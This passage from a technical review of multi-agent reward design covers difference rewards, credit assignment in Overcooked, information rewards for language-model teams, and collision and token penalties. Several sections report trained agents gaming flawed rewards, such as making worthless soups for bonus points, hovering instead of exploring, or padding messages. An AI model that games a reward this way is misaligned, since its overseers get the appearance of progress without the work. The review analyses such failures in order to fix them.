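to the team total, which is highest when six people come. There are four times as many agents as the seven nights can comfortably hold, so the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and sends the remaining 132 to the last one. Each agent keeps a running estimate of what each night pays and mostly picks the best.

In a typical outcome after 2,000 weeks, the difference reward produced exactly that arrangement and a team total of 13.05 per week. The team reward produced 6.01, and the third reward, which split each night's value equally among the people who came, produced 3.25.

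The equal split fails in the same way as the searchers' own shares. An agent's share of a night is e^(−*x*/6), which is always positive and higher on a quieter night. So agents keep moving to the quietest night until all seven have 24 visitors and are overcrowded. Under the difference reward, an agent on a night with 24 visitors gets about −0.06, because the night would be better without it. An agent on the sacrificed night gets almost exactly 0 and would get about −0.03 for joining a night that already has six visitors, so it stays.

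Agents trained on the team reward eventually succeeded, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. In an easier version, where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. The difference reward was also easier to compute in this problem, because an agent needs only the attendance on its own night, while the team reward requires the attendance on all seven.

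That convenience depends on knowing the formula for the team total, *G*. In a simulator or a game with explicit scoring, the designer can recompute *G* with one action removed. When the only feedback is a final judgement from outside, the designer has to estimate *G* without that action or run the task again.

### Removing a message

Messages complicate difference rewards because they affect the result only through what their receivers do. Suppose A finds a target and tells B, and both arrive, for a team total of 2. If the designer deletes A's message from the record but leaves B at the target, the total is still 2, so A's difference reward for the message is 0, as it would be for any other message.

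The theorem of Wolpert and colleagues avoids this by removing everything the agent's action affects, which here includes B's later moves. With those moves removed, only A is at the target, the total is 1, and A earns 1 for the message. The resulting situation may be physically impossible, but the designer only has to evaluate *G* on it, not simulate it.

The other option is to run B again without the message. If B would have found the target alone half the time, A earns 0.5 on average. Both versions are aligned. Blanking B's moves credits A with arrivals that would have happened anyway, but it does so whether or not A sends the message, so A still gains 0.5 on average from sending it. Running B again takes extra computation but gives a cleaner signal.

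Either way, the sender receives the whole benefit of its message. In the earlier four-agent example, where a message raises the team's total by 0.57, the sender gains 0.57 under a difference reward and 0.1425 under the group average.

### Sharing rewards along a network

Chu and colleagues designed the neighbour share for systems like traffic lights, where an agent's influence spreads from one intersection to the next. Each agent controls one intersection, and its own result is the negative of the queue lengths on its incoming lanes. They simulated rush-hour traffic on a 5 × 5 grid and on a network of 28 intersections in Monaco. They also simulated cars following one another under adaptive cruise control.

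They argue that α < 1 helps learning because each agent sees only its own surroundings and its neighbours' messages, and can't predict queues on the far side of the city from those. Scaling down distant rewards reduces the part of the reward that the agent can't predict. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019) had already proposed the same factor, and also applied it to the information agents receive about their neighbours' surroundings.

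The same α can make some agents more selfish than others. At α = 0.5, an intersection in the corner of the grid puts about 27% of its total reward weight on its own queues, while the one in the centre puts about 16% on its own because it has more close neighbours. A designer who wants every agent to be equally selfish has to rescale the weights.

Distance also affects whether a message is worth sending. If a message lowers the sender's reward by 0.03 and raises a receiver's by 0.2, it is worth sending to a neighbour when α is above 0.15, to a receiver two links away when α is above 0.39, and to one five links away when α is above 0.68. A low α therefore supports messages between neighbours but discourages an agent from reporting something that matters only to distant agents.

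NeurComm, the message system in the same paper, mostly avoids this problem. Agents send messages to their neighbours at every step, with no gate, and each message contains the agent's observation, its latest action probabilities and its internal state. The channel is differentiable, so gradients from the receivers' errors update the sender's network, and the receivers' rewards include those of other agents. α mainly changes how agents act and what their messages are useful for.

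Chu and colleagues report that a suitable α improved learning for algorithms without communication. The benefit was less clear for agents that could communicate, probably because agents that hear about distant conditions have less need to ignore distant rewards. They also report that NeurComm learned faster and controlled traffic better than earlier message systems such as CommNet and DIAL.

#### Dropping rewards an agent cannot affect

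Distance is only a rough guide to which teammates' rewards an agent can affect. In *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021) remove a teammate's reward from an agent's update only if the agent's action cannot affect it. They prove that this leaves the expected update unchanged, so the agent still learns to maximise the sum of all rewards, with less noise. In the search example, A would keep the rewards of B and C and drop the other nine, so its gain would be the full +1 with no spread.

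Their example is a factory where one robot puts wheels on a conveyor belt, another puts car bodies on it, and a third assembles the cars. The wheel robot and the body robot can ignore each other's rewards, but neither can ignore the assembler's. The links between agents can also change over time, for example when two cars approach the same junction.

The algorithm estimates these links with a network that predicts each agent's future reward and learns how much attention to give every other agent. The update drops any pair whose attention falls below a threshold, which rises from 0 to 0.01 over the first 15,000 episodes so that the network has time to learn which agents matter. In tests, the algorithm beat both ordinary shared-reward training and agents that maximised only their own rewards.

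Messages make this riskier. Early in training no one understands A's messages, so A doesn't affect B, and the algorithm could drop B's reward from A's update before the two have learned to communicate. The slow start of the threshold helps, but a designer should probably keep B's reward in A's update whenever the two share a channel.

### Who gets the credit in Overcooked

Designers usually add smaller rewards for useful intermediate steps, because the final result comes too rarely to learn from. They must then decide which agent gets each reward. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, tested how much that decision matters in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game.

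In their hardest layout, a counter separates the two chefs. One has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots, so everything has to pass across the counter. A delivered three-onion soup earns 20, which the chefs split equally. The game also gives 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a useful dish and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. The chefs cannot send messages, but passing an onion resembles sending one, since it takes the supplier time and only lets the other chef earn.

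Urgun and Gungor trained five pairs of chefs with the small rewards split equally, and five pairs with each small reward going only to the chef who acted. The reward amounts were the same in both groups. The pairs that split the small rewards averaged a return of 65.6, about three soups per 400-step episode. The other pairs averaged 0.4, or one soup every fifty episodes.

They repeated the test on a better reward that a language model had written for the same kitchen. That reward gave the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5 for a placement by the cook. The comparison version gave the cook 6 and the supplier nothing, which left the team's total unchanged. The return fell from about 68 to 0.4, and it fell in all five training runs. Useful placements dropped from 13.8 per episode to 2.1.

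Urgun and Gungor conclude that the supplier stops supplying once it gets no share. That describes the behavior correctly, but the supplier still received 10 for every soup the team delivered. It lost only the frequent, immediate reward that would have taught it to pass onions before the pair had ever made a proper soup. Chefs trained on the delivery reward alone scored 0 in this kitchen. So a reward can be roughly aligned over a whole episode and still fail because the part that reaches one agent comes too late and too rarely.

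The game's own bonuses had another flaw, which makes the comparison of 65.6 with 0.4 harder to interpret. The 5 points for picking up a soup applied even to soups nobody had ordered. In 150 episodes with these bonuses going to the acting chef, the pairs delivered 407 soups, all worthless, and 386 of them contained a single onion. The suppliers in these episodes were still passing items. The 4.5/1.5 test is better evidence, because agents no longer gained from making worthless soups under that reward.

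#### Checking a formula before training

Urgun and Gungor found such flaws by replaying recorded moments from the game. They ran each moment twice in the simulator, once with the chef acting and once with both chefs standing still, and compared that chef's reward to see whether the formula favoured the action. Picking up a worthless soup earned the chef 5 more than when both chefs stood still.

This one-step alignment test is easy to run and catches obvious mistakes, but passing it isn't enough. The return was still 0 after the language model penalised both kinds of worthless action. Adding shared credit for placements and a small penalty for picking up a dish too early raised the return to 110.7 in a single development run. Correcting the remaining flaw and crediting the supplier when the cook collected a proper soup raised it to 128.7.

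They found a similar flaw in a foraging game where two agents have to lift each piece of food together. The hand-written reward function rewarded an agent for getting closer to its own nearest food. When such a move took the pair further from any food they could both reach, the agent still received 0.056 on average. The repaired reward gave −0.010 for those moves.

The experiments involve only two agents and one language model, and five training runs per condition is few for results this variable. The return of 65.6 has a standard deviation of 32.7 across runs, and the language model's reward scored 87.2 on one set of five runs and about 68 on another. The gap between 68 and 0.4 is large enough to remain despite this variation. The finding applies only to algorithms that keep each agent's reward separate, because if an algorithm adds the rewards together first, it makes no difference which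 agent receives them.

### Rewarding the message itself

When a teammate's success depends on information, the designer can score the information directly. CoSIR, the method in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, does this in a task where the environment has all the information. A table rates four options on five attributes as poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1), and the team has to find the option with the highest total. The team has two to four agents, and each sees part of the table.

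For each agent, a program works out the probability that each option is best, given the ratings the agent has seen or heard. It does this exactly, by counting the complete tables that fit. The team's surprisal is then

surprisal = −(sum over agents of log₂ of the probability each gives to the correct option),

and the value of a message is the surprisal before it minus the surprisal after it. Suppose only Agent 1 knows that option A is safe. Hearing this raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for Agent 2 and for Agent 3. Each listener's surprisal falls by one bit, so the message is worth two bits.

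The sender's actual reward is lower. In training, each listener misses a message 30% of the time, so CoSIR multiplies the value by 0.7. It also subtracts 0.01 per statement as a reading penalty, so the sender receives 1.39 for the two-bit message.

CoSIR penalizes a speaker by at least 0.05 for inventing a rating, even if the rating happens to push listeners towards the right option. A true rating never earns a negative information reward, even if it misleads listeners for a while. If true ratings could be penalized, an agent that knew of the best option's one weakness would learn not to mention it.

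The reward for a question cannot exceed two bits, and it shrinks if the teammate who knows the answer may not get another turn to speak. Asking for a rating the agent has already heard earns 30% of the usual value.

When one message contains several ratings, CoSIR divides its value among them and uses each rating's share to reinforce only the words that state it. It also compares sixteen candidate messages written at the same point in the same conversation. This removes nearly all the noise from teammates, so sensitivity is about as good as it can be. Alignment is less certain because the program assumes that listeners reason perfectly from the ratings, and a real language model may not.

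The method transferred to other tasks. After training only on rating tables, three small models took seven other collaboration tests, each scored from 0 to 100. Models trained with CoSIR scored higher on the sum of the seven than models trained in the same set-up but rewarded only for the team's final outcome. The gain was 20.72 points for Qwen3-8B, 22.95 for Qwen3-4B and 24.86 for Gemma-3-4B, or about 3 to 3.5 points per test. CoSIR rewards agents for their private choices and calculations as well as their messages, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from rewarding messages.

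The change in behaviour was modest too. On one test, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. But in a separate analysis of failures across the three models, agents withheld information in 18.7% of conversations, compared with 18.5% before training. The main limit is that the reward needs a complete table of facts and a known right answer. Most real tasks have neither, so they would need another way to score messages.

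### Withholding a message to see what it was worth

Training can also price a message by taking it away and asking the listener again, which is a difference reward for messages. Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026), in *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, tried this with groups of two to six speakers, each looking at one image of the same scene. Every speaker sends one message of at most 60 words, all at the same time. A listener that sees no images then answers a multiple-choice question. The team's reward *R* is the probability the listener gives to the right answer, and each speaker's credit is

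team advantage + λ × (*R* − *R* without this speaker's message) / spread,

where λ sets how much the speaker's own part counts, and the spread is the standard deviation of these differences. If the listener gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, and 0.4 once speaker 2's message is gone, speaker 2 gets extra credit for the 0.3. A speaker whose message makes no difference gets only the team's part.

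Chaudhuri and Ghosh compared this with the plain team advantage and with a version that replaces a speaker's message with another the same speaker had written for the same question. They scored each on questions that a model could not answer without seeing images.

| Training | Accuracy | Words per message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 43.5 |
| Team advantage only | 34.7% | 48.6 |
| Message withheld | 35.2% | 108.0 |
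| Message swapped | 21.9% | 131.7 |
| One model that sees every image | 38.7% | none |

The half-point lead for withholding is about three of the 677 questions, and the speakers got it with messages nearly twice as long as the 60-word limit. The reward didn't penalise length. Among the methods that kept to the limit, the plain team advantage did best. It also beat withholding when they repeated the training on another model, InternVL3.5-8B. They don't claim that any of these credit methods is best in general, and the results don't support that.

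Withholding one message at a time also misses the value of messages that repeat each other. Suppose two speakers report the same decisive fact, and the listener gives the right answer 0.7 with either message or both, and 0.3 with neither. Removing one message changes nothing, so each speaker's own part is 0, although together they added 0.4. Averaging what each message adds over the orders in which the messages could have arrived fixes this. Whichever comes first adds 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each speaker gets 0.2. This average is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, and CoSIR uses it when its simpler way of dividing a message's value doesn't work. It takes four evaluations for two messages and about a thousand for ten.

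When Chaudhuri and Ghosh added training questions that the listener could answer without any messages, accuracy under the withholding method fell to 27.2%, slightly below the accuracy with no training, and messages shrank from 108 words to 29. The speakers had learned that the team often got its reward whatever they wrote. Withholding should have given a useless message no extra credit, but the team term still reinforced it. Adding a personal term doesn't remove the team term's weaknesses, so designers should keep tasks that don't need communication out of the training set.

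### Adding a term for the agent's own job

Agents with different jobs may need different rewards even when they share one goal. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld with two agents that couldn't communicate. Food appears at the end of one of five corridors, and a shelter elsewhere breaks down with probability 0.3 at each step. The team does best if one agent gathers food and the other repairs the shelter. Each agent adjusted its own reward formula during the task to raise the team's score. These pairs beat pairs that used the team's reward directly, even when both had the same total computing time per decision. They also specialised better than pairs that had to share one learned formula.

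Most designers write such terms by hand. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, gave each language-model agent

reward = α × team reward + local reward,

with α = 1, which they didn't tune. (This α weights the team reward and has nothing to do with distance.) With α at 1, the two parts count equally, as in a mixed reward with *w* = 0.5.

In Zhao and colleagues' programming team, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. The team reward is the share of a fixed set of hidden tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is 80% that same share, plus 10% for code that compiles and 10% for code that runs. Adding it to the team reward nearly counts the team reward twice, so the two can hardly conflict. The tester's local reward mostly depends on whether a program known to be correct passes its tests. This discourages wrong tests, but a trivial test that any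 program would pass also scores well. Zhao and colleagues also describe a measure of whether the tests catch deliberately broken programs, which addresses this problem.

They tested how much the detailed rewards mattered on three puzzles, where one agent writes code to find a solution and another decides on the final moves. In the simplified version, the team reward was 1 for solving the puzzle and 0 otherwise, and the local reward only checked that the agent's output had the right format. Accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on the box-pushing game Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on finding a path through a grid, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku, so the detailed rewards added at most 4 points. The test simplified both rewards together and left out the coder and tester, whose jobs differ most, so it doesn't show how much a local reward helps a team like that.

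## Adding collision, time and message costs

The rewards described so far are mostly for reaching a goal. Many tasks also need penalties for hitting a teammate, taking too long or communicating too much. Each penalty changes what an agent gains by communicating, and a penalty that is large compared with the other rewards can teach agents to do nothing.

### Who pays for a crash

Suppose cars A and B are approaching a junction and neither can see the other. If both drive on, they crash 20% of the time, and a crash costs 10. If A announces its position, B waits two steps, which costs B 0.23, and they don't crash.

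If both drivers are penalized for a crash, the announcement is worth 2 to A on average and 1.77 to B. Because A is also penalized, it gains by sending the announcement even if nothing else in its reward depends on B. If only a car that drives into an occupied cell is penalized, and A is sitting in that cell, the announcement is still worth 1.77 to B but nothing to A. In a team of ten, if sending a message reduces the sender's reward by 0.03, the break-even formula from earlier gives the share of A's reward that would have to come from the group average before A gained from the message as about 15%.

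*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses a lopsided penalty of this kind. A robot gets −1 if it tries to enter a cell where another robot is standing, or if it and another robot try to enter the same free cell at once. Two robots heading for the same cell therefore have a reason to tell each other, while a parked robot loses nothing when another runs into it. The rest of the reward partly makes up for this. Each robot gets 0.5 when it first reaches its goal and another 1 when all the robots are at their goals together, so a parked robot still gains from warning another robot if the collision would keep the others from finishing.

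Penalizing both drivers also has a drawback when each car has its own reward. If A claims the junction for longer than it needs, only B loses reward for the extra waiting. Under a team reward, A would share that loss.

Designers can also avoid using a collision penalty. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of path finding for several agents, describes systems that treat collisions as a hard constraint and rule out any move that would immediately cause one. A car that fails to announce itself then loses only time, so its incentive to communicate depends on the size of the time penalty.

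### The traffic junction

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) tests CommNet on a driving task that later work on communication has often reused. Cars enter a 14 × 14 grid from four directions, with at most ten on the grid at once, and each follows one of three routes across a junction. At every step, a car either moves forward one cell or brakes. It sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it but can send messages to all the other cars. Two cars collide when they occupy the same cell, which gives a reward of −10 but doesn't stop or remove either car. Each car also receives −0.01τ at every step, where τ is the number of steps since it arrived. An episode lasts 40 steps.

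A ten-step crossing has a total time penalty of 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 0.55. Waiting two more steps adds 0.11 and 0.12, or 0.23 in total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the car's collision risk by more than 2.3 percentage points. The penalty for waiting grows the longer a car has been on the grid. After 30 steps, two more add 0.63, so waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 6.3 points.

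#### How the cars share the cost

In CommNet, Sukhbaatar and colleagues give every car the same reward, the sum of all collisions and delays on the grid, whatever that car contributed. Singh and colleagues, who reused the task for IC3Net, describe CommNet's reward as a global average. But the formula in the CommNet paper is a sum, as is the one in *ACCNet* (2017), which copied the set-up.

IC3Net penalizes each car only for its own delays and collisions. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) specifies this kind of individual reward, in which a car receives a penalty of 10 for every other car it collides with, so each car in a three-car collision is penalized 20.

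The table compares the rules for a two-car crash when ten cars are on the grid.

| Rule | Each of the two drivers pays | Each of the other eight pays | Two extra steps cost the waiting car | Waiting pays if it cuts the risk by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own costs only (IC3Net) | 10 | 0 | 0.23 | 2.3 points |
| Average of all ten cars' own costs | 2 | 2 | 0.023 | 1.15 points |
| Sum, with the crash counted once (CommNet) | 10 | 10 | 0.23 | 2.3 points |

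Averaging the rewards makes a car more willing to wait, because its reward then includes the other car's loss as well as its own. But it also brings back the credit problem, since a crash on the far side of the grid lowers car A's reward as much as one that A caused. The penalty also depends on the number of cars, which changes during an episode. A crash lowers each car's reward by 10 when there are two cars on the grid, but by 2 when there are ten. Summing the rewards keeps the penalty the same however many cars there are.

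#### What the cars told one another

Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded the vectors that trained cars sent, most of which were close to zero. To interpret the others, they ran the simulation with just two cars and noted both cars' locations whenever one braked. Certain messages consistently came from a car at one particular spot when the other car braked at a place where it would otherwise have risked a collision. On each of the four incoming roads, the signal was strongest at one location. So the cars had learned to report their position where this helped avoid collisions, with no penalty for sending messages.

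The cars had also learned some fixed right-of-way rules. Cars from the left never gave way to the others. In *ACCNet*, which used four cars, the left and right cars always braked to let the other two through. A shared reward makes such a rule easy to learn, because every car gets the same reward no matter which one waits. With individual rewards, the cars that always brake would lose reward to let the others through.

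The arithmetic implies that a selfish car should announce itself, but these experiments didn't test whether it would. CommNet's cars had one shared reward. Singh and colleagues gave their cars individual rewards but fixed the communication gate open for this task, so the cars couldn't choose whether to communicate.

#### Would the success rate catch a parked car?

Both papers count an episode as a success if no cars collide, however long the cars take. A car that never moves loses a good deal of reward but doesn't affect success unless another car hits it. The next table shows when a car with individual rewards that is on the grid from the first step would lose less reward by parking than by crossing. It uses the episode lengths of IC3Net's three levels and assumes that the car crosses in a straight line from one edge to the other.

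| Level | Steps | Cost of standing still throughout | Cost of driving straight across | Standing still is cheaper if the collision risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 7 × 7 | 20 | 2.1 | 0.28 | 18% |
| Medium, 14 × 14 | 40 | 8.2 | 1.05 | 72% |
| Hard, 18 × 18 | 60 | 18.3 | 1.71 | never, for a single collision |

Standing still for 40 steps brings a smaller penalty than one collision, but parking is better than driving only if the car would be very likely to collide. The incentive to park is much stronger on the easy level. Cars that arrive late have this incentive on every level, because a car with fewer steps left than it needs to cross receives the same time penalty whether it drives or parks, so any collision risk makes parking better.

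On the medium level, an episode could count as a success even if traffic came to a complete standstill. Each approach road has about six cells before the junction, so ten cars could drive in, queue and stay there without colliding. If they stopped at the edge of the grid instead, new arrivals would presumably collide with them and the episode would count as a failure. Singh and colleagues' cars without communication crashed in most episodes, so they had not learned to queue and wait. A designer reusing this task should still log how many cars reach their exit and how long they take. A small bonus for reaching the exit would also give late arrivals a reason to move.

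### Cooperative navigation

In cooperative navigation, agents move around an open two-dimensional space and have to spread out so that every landmark has an agent near it. In the version in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), the agents share a reward based on how close the nearest agent is to each landmark, and they incur a penalty when they collide. The paper used this task to compare DDPG, in which each agent learns separately, with MADDPG, in which each agent has a critic that receives every agent's observations and actions during training. With two agents, MADDPG had almost half as many collisions per episode as DDPG, and its agents ended slightly closer to the landmarks. Both algorithms were trained with the same penalty, so a high collision count does not by itself mean that the penalty is too small.

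The Farama Foundation now maintains the task in its open-source libraries PettingZoo and MPE2, where it is called *Simple Spread*. The designer chooses a number called local_ratio, and each agent gets

reward = −local_ratio × (number of agents it is touching) − (1 − local_ratio) × (sum over landmarks of the distance to the nearest agent).

The default is 0.5, with three agents and 25 steps. At that setting, touching a teammate for one step reduces the reward as much as having one landmark one unit further from its nearest agent for that step. The agents start in a square only two units wide. At 0.9, the same touch reduces the reward as much as nine units of extra distance.

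Raising local_ratio increases the weight of the collision penalty relative to the landmark reward, but it doesn't change who receives each one. The penalty always falls only on the agents that touch, and the landmark reward is always shared. *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead penalises everyone, giving all three agents an identical reward that includes −1 for collisions. It adds test versions with −5 and −50, which would suit anyone studying how a trained team copes with heavier collision penalties.

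The PettingZoo code marks the agents as silent, so the message slots in each agent's observation always contain zeros. By default the agents also see each other's positions, so they would have little to report anyway. To study communication, a designer has to let the agents send messages and hide some information from them, for example with the MPE2 option that shows each agent only its nearest neighbours. Unlike the reward, the function that counts collisions for benchmarking mistakenly counts the agent itself, so every agent registers at least one collision at every step.

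### Penalties that stop agents moving

The size of a collision penalty reflects how bad a collision is, and it also affects whether agents learn the main task.

In *IMAGINE*, Leite, Conceição and Grilo (2026) trained small teams of simulated drones to explore indoor spaces. The drones shared sensor readings and maps with teammates in range, and all received the same reward for any area new to the team. When the researchers added a penalty of 3 per collision, a value based on earlier single-agent work, the drones learned to stay in place.

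A drone earns a reward of 1 for uncovering the most new area possible in a single step, so a crash penalty of 3 cancels three steps of perfect exploration. If a beginner uncovers only a tenth of that area per step, the same penalty cancels 30 steps. A beginner that crashes more often than once in 30 steps therefore earns less by moving than by hovering, which earns 0. A drone that learns early on to hover never explores well enough to make up for the penalty.

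Leite and colleagues also tried ending the episode whenever drones collided, to teach them to avoid collisions. Fixed-length episodes did better by a factor of five. Their final reward has no collision penalty and counts only newly discovered area, so a drone that gets stuck or hits something earns less because it discovers less.

Ending an episode early penalizes agents only if they would have earned positive total reward in the remaining steps. In the traffic junction, every reward is negative, so ending the episode at a crash would spare the cars their remaining time penalties. A car that crashed at step 5 would receive a collision penalty of 10 but avoid up to about 8 in time penalties.

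#### Varying the weight

In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) varied the weight on collisions in cooperative navigation. For each pair of agents, their system learns one estimate of how much an action will help to cover the landmarks and another of how many collisions will follow. When the agents choose their moves, the system multiplies the collision estimate by a weight λ and adds it to the coverage estimate. Suppose one move scores 10 for coverage and −5 for collisions, and a safer one scores 9 and −1. The riskier move has the higher total at λ = 0, but at λ = 0.5 the safer one does, by 8.5 to 7.5. Because λ is not used in training, one trained model can run at every setting.

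With three agents and λ between 0.05 and 1, the teams covered 70–82% of the landmarks at 93–99% safety. Both ends of the range were worse:

- Near λ = 0, agents collided more and also covered fewer landmarks, because several of them went for the same one.
- At λ = 5 and above, the collision estimate drowned out the landmarks. The agents moved erratically to dodge one another, which sometimes caused new collisions.

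So a moderate penalty helped with the main goal by keeping agents from crowding. I would be careful with the result for the largest penalties, though, because the collision estimate assumes that agents go back to ignoring collisions after the current move. That assumption becomes less accurate as λ grows, so some of the panicky dodging may come from this mismatch and not from the size of the penalty. The agents also pass through each other in this simulation, so a collision never knocks them off course.

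#### A bigger penalty may not buy more distance

Raising the collision penalty doesn't reliably make agents keep their distance from obstacles either. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained a policy to reach a goal without hitting pillars, then raised the penalty from 0.2 to 5 and to 10, with ten training runs for each. The larger penalties changed the policy's distance from the pillars only partially and unreliably. A different reward term, a potential that steers the policy away from the pillars, produced a safety margin in every run. The paper didn't test penalties above 10, so a larger one might still work.

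This is probably because, when only contact is penalised, a policy that clears a pillar by a millimetre gets the same reward as one that clears it by ten centimetres. If the designer wants a margin, the reward should start to fall before contact. If agents might freeze, the penalty can come later in training. MPE2 has a built-in option that first trains agents only to cover landmarks, then restores the collision penalty in a later stage.

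### Spreading the penalty over the group

A collision between agents involves at least two of them, while a collision with a wall involves only one. *One for All, All for One* (2026), which plans paths for several agents through a maze, divides its penalties accordingly. Each agent receives its own penalties for closeness to walls, speed and acceleration, and path length. All the agents share the penalty for getting close to one another. This penalty applies even before contact and is zero only when two agents are at least two radii plus a margin apart.

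Keeping the wall penalty individual is sensible, since sharing it would only add noise to the other agents' rewards. The formula averages the rest of the penalty over all pairs of agents, and the number of pairs grows quickly with team size. Three agents form 3 pairs and ten agents form 45, so the same near miss reduces each agent's reward by only a fifteenth as much in the larger team. A designer who tunes the weight on a small team and then adds agents will get a team that takes more collision risks, unless they also raise the weight.

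Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, looked for the right amount of sharing in simulated traffic, with more than 40 vehicles in some scenes. Each car's training reward was

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × average reward of the cars nearby.

At φ = 0° a car is trained only on its own reward, at 90° only on its neighbourhood's reward, and at 45° on both equally. Peng and colleagues found that selfish cars drove aggressively and caused critical failures, while cars trained on the sum of everyone's rewards did odd things such as sacrificing themselves for the group.

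To find something in between, they gave each car a random φ from 0° to 90° during training and let it see its own value. Then they tested the whole population at one fixed φ after another, and the success rate peaked at a particular angle. Because finding that angle by hand takes a lot of work, their full method, CoPO, adjusts φ during training in whichever direction raises the average reward of all the cars. It outperformed the methods they compared it with. However, φ applies to the whole reward, so the cars share rewards for progress along the road as well as penalties for crashes, and the experiment doesn't show what sharing only the crash penalty would do.

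### Charging for words

Collision penalties usually give agents a reason to communicate, while message penalties directly discourage it. In *CollabBench*, each message took the household agents a time step, and they nearly stopped sending any. For language models, the natural choice is to penalize token use, since messages, reasoning and tool calls all consume tokens.

Jha and colleagues give a team of *N* agents, each with an allowance of *L* tokens, the reward

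*R* = *S* × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's total allowance *NL* that it used),

where *S* is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails. A team that solves the problem with half its allowance gets 0.875. One that uses everything gets 0.75, which is still far better than failing. There is no separate charge for messages, so an agent that can save its teammates 500 tokens of searching by writing 30 has every reason to write them.

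Failing teams receive no token penalty. Jha and colleagues explain that penalizing them would reward a failing team for quitting early, and their algorithm would greatly amplify this effect because it divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail, seven after using up their tokens and one after giving up at once. With a token penalty, the seven would get −0.25 and the quitter about 0. After division by the spread, the quitter's advantage would be roughly 2.5, the same as a team would get for being the only one of eight to solve the problem. At the start of the number-pooling task, all eight attempts failed on about 27 of every 32 problems, so nearly the whole first update would have taught the agents to give up.

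The same division also matters late in training. Once teams succeed 93% of the time, all eight succeed on about 56% of problems. On those problems, the teams' rewards differ only because of how many tokens they used, and the division turns that small difference into a large one. This may help keep each agent to a single short broadcast, but it could also teach agents to skip an extra check on tasks where the check is occasionally worth its tokens.

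If the team's allowance is 8,000 tokens, for example, a 40-token message lowers a successful team's reward by 0.00125, so it is worth sending if it raises the chance of success by a little over a tenth of a percentage point. This penalty is very small, and it shrinks as the team grows. With sixteen agents instead of four, the total allowance is four times as large, so the same message lowers the reward by a quarter as much.

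The penalty also covers only the tokens an agent generates, so broadcasting a message to fifteen teammates incurs no more penalty than sending it to one, even though the broadcast takes up space in fifteen context windows. CoSIR's small penalty per statement is one way to account for reading.

#### Costs that no formula lists

Penalizing messages by size can also get the priorities wrong. In *IMAGINE*, drones shared live sensor readings whenever they were in range and sent their entire maps each time they regained contact. The maps used 99% of the bandwidth, while the sensor readings used 1% and supplied 85% of the map cells that drones got from each other early on, and 60% later. A penalty per byte would have fallen almost entirely on the maps, which is probably right, although the maps supplied a growing share of what the drones knew. Leite and colleagues attribute the waste to drones sending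 whole, uncompressed maps instead of only the new parts. Fixing the message format would be better than adding a penalty.

More communication also made these drones explore worse, even though the reward included no penalty for communicating. Teams of two to four did best with no link or a limited one, and worst when every drone passed on everything it heard. Leite and colleagues suspect that the drones had learned to avoid any area marked as explored because it gave no further reward. One level has a central chamber that drones must cross to reach the other rooms. Once a teammate had reported the chamber as explored, the others stayed out of it and got stuck. If this explanation is right, the messages were accurate, and the problem was that the reward gave drones nothing for crossing explored areas.

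### A deadline instead of a charge

In *Avalon-M1*, General Reasoning stops each episode at a time limit, and the team keeps whatever reward it has earned by then. Writing messages uses some of that time, but messages are useful if they let agents work in parallel.

Suppose a program takes one agent four hours to write and the limit is three. The agent writes three quarters of the program in that time. Two agents who split the work evenly and each spend 15 minutes on messages finish in two and a quarter hours. With a limit of ten hours, the single agent also finishes, so splitting the work earns no extra reward. The deadline affects what agents learn only when it is too short for one agent to finish alone.

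A time limit can also be too short. On EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks, teams fell behind a single agent at first, while they were hiring and planning. Teams with two or four hires overtook it after about 24 minutes of estimated running time and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12 hours. Under a 20-minute limit, training would presumably have taught the chief executive to hire nobody. General Reasoning raised the limit as training went on, and some episodes lasted more than five hours.

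A deadline doesn't discourage wasted computing, because eight agents talking constantly in parallel take no longer than one. The computing power that teams spent on communication per hour of running time grew over training, as did performance. The agents of Jha and colleagues, who were penalized for tokens, instead cut their messages to one each. The tasks differ too much to credit the penalty for this, since four agents with one number each have little to discuss. But a designer who has to pay for computing as well as time would need both a deadline and a token penalty, and the penalty should apply only to teams that succeed.

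## Comparing the designs in a fair experiment

A designer choosing between two rewards has to train teams on both. Published comparisons often change more than the reward, so when one design performs better, the cause may be a better network or more careful tuning.

### What to hold constant

A designer may want to know whether the two searchers should train on the team average or on a headcount bonus. Both rewards need to be tested with the same learning algorithm, network, message channel and number of practice episodes. Training also needs to be tuned separately for each reward, with equal effort. A learning rate that suits one reward can be too high for another with larger values, so tuning on the team average and then swapping in the bonus favors the team average.

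The designer also needs to judge both pairs by the same task return, because their training rewards are on different scales. When both searchers reach the target, the pair collects 2 under the team average and 3 under a bonus of 0.5 per teammate, for the same performance. The share of searches in which both arrive is a fair measure because it is calculated the same way for both pairs.

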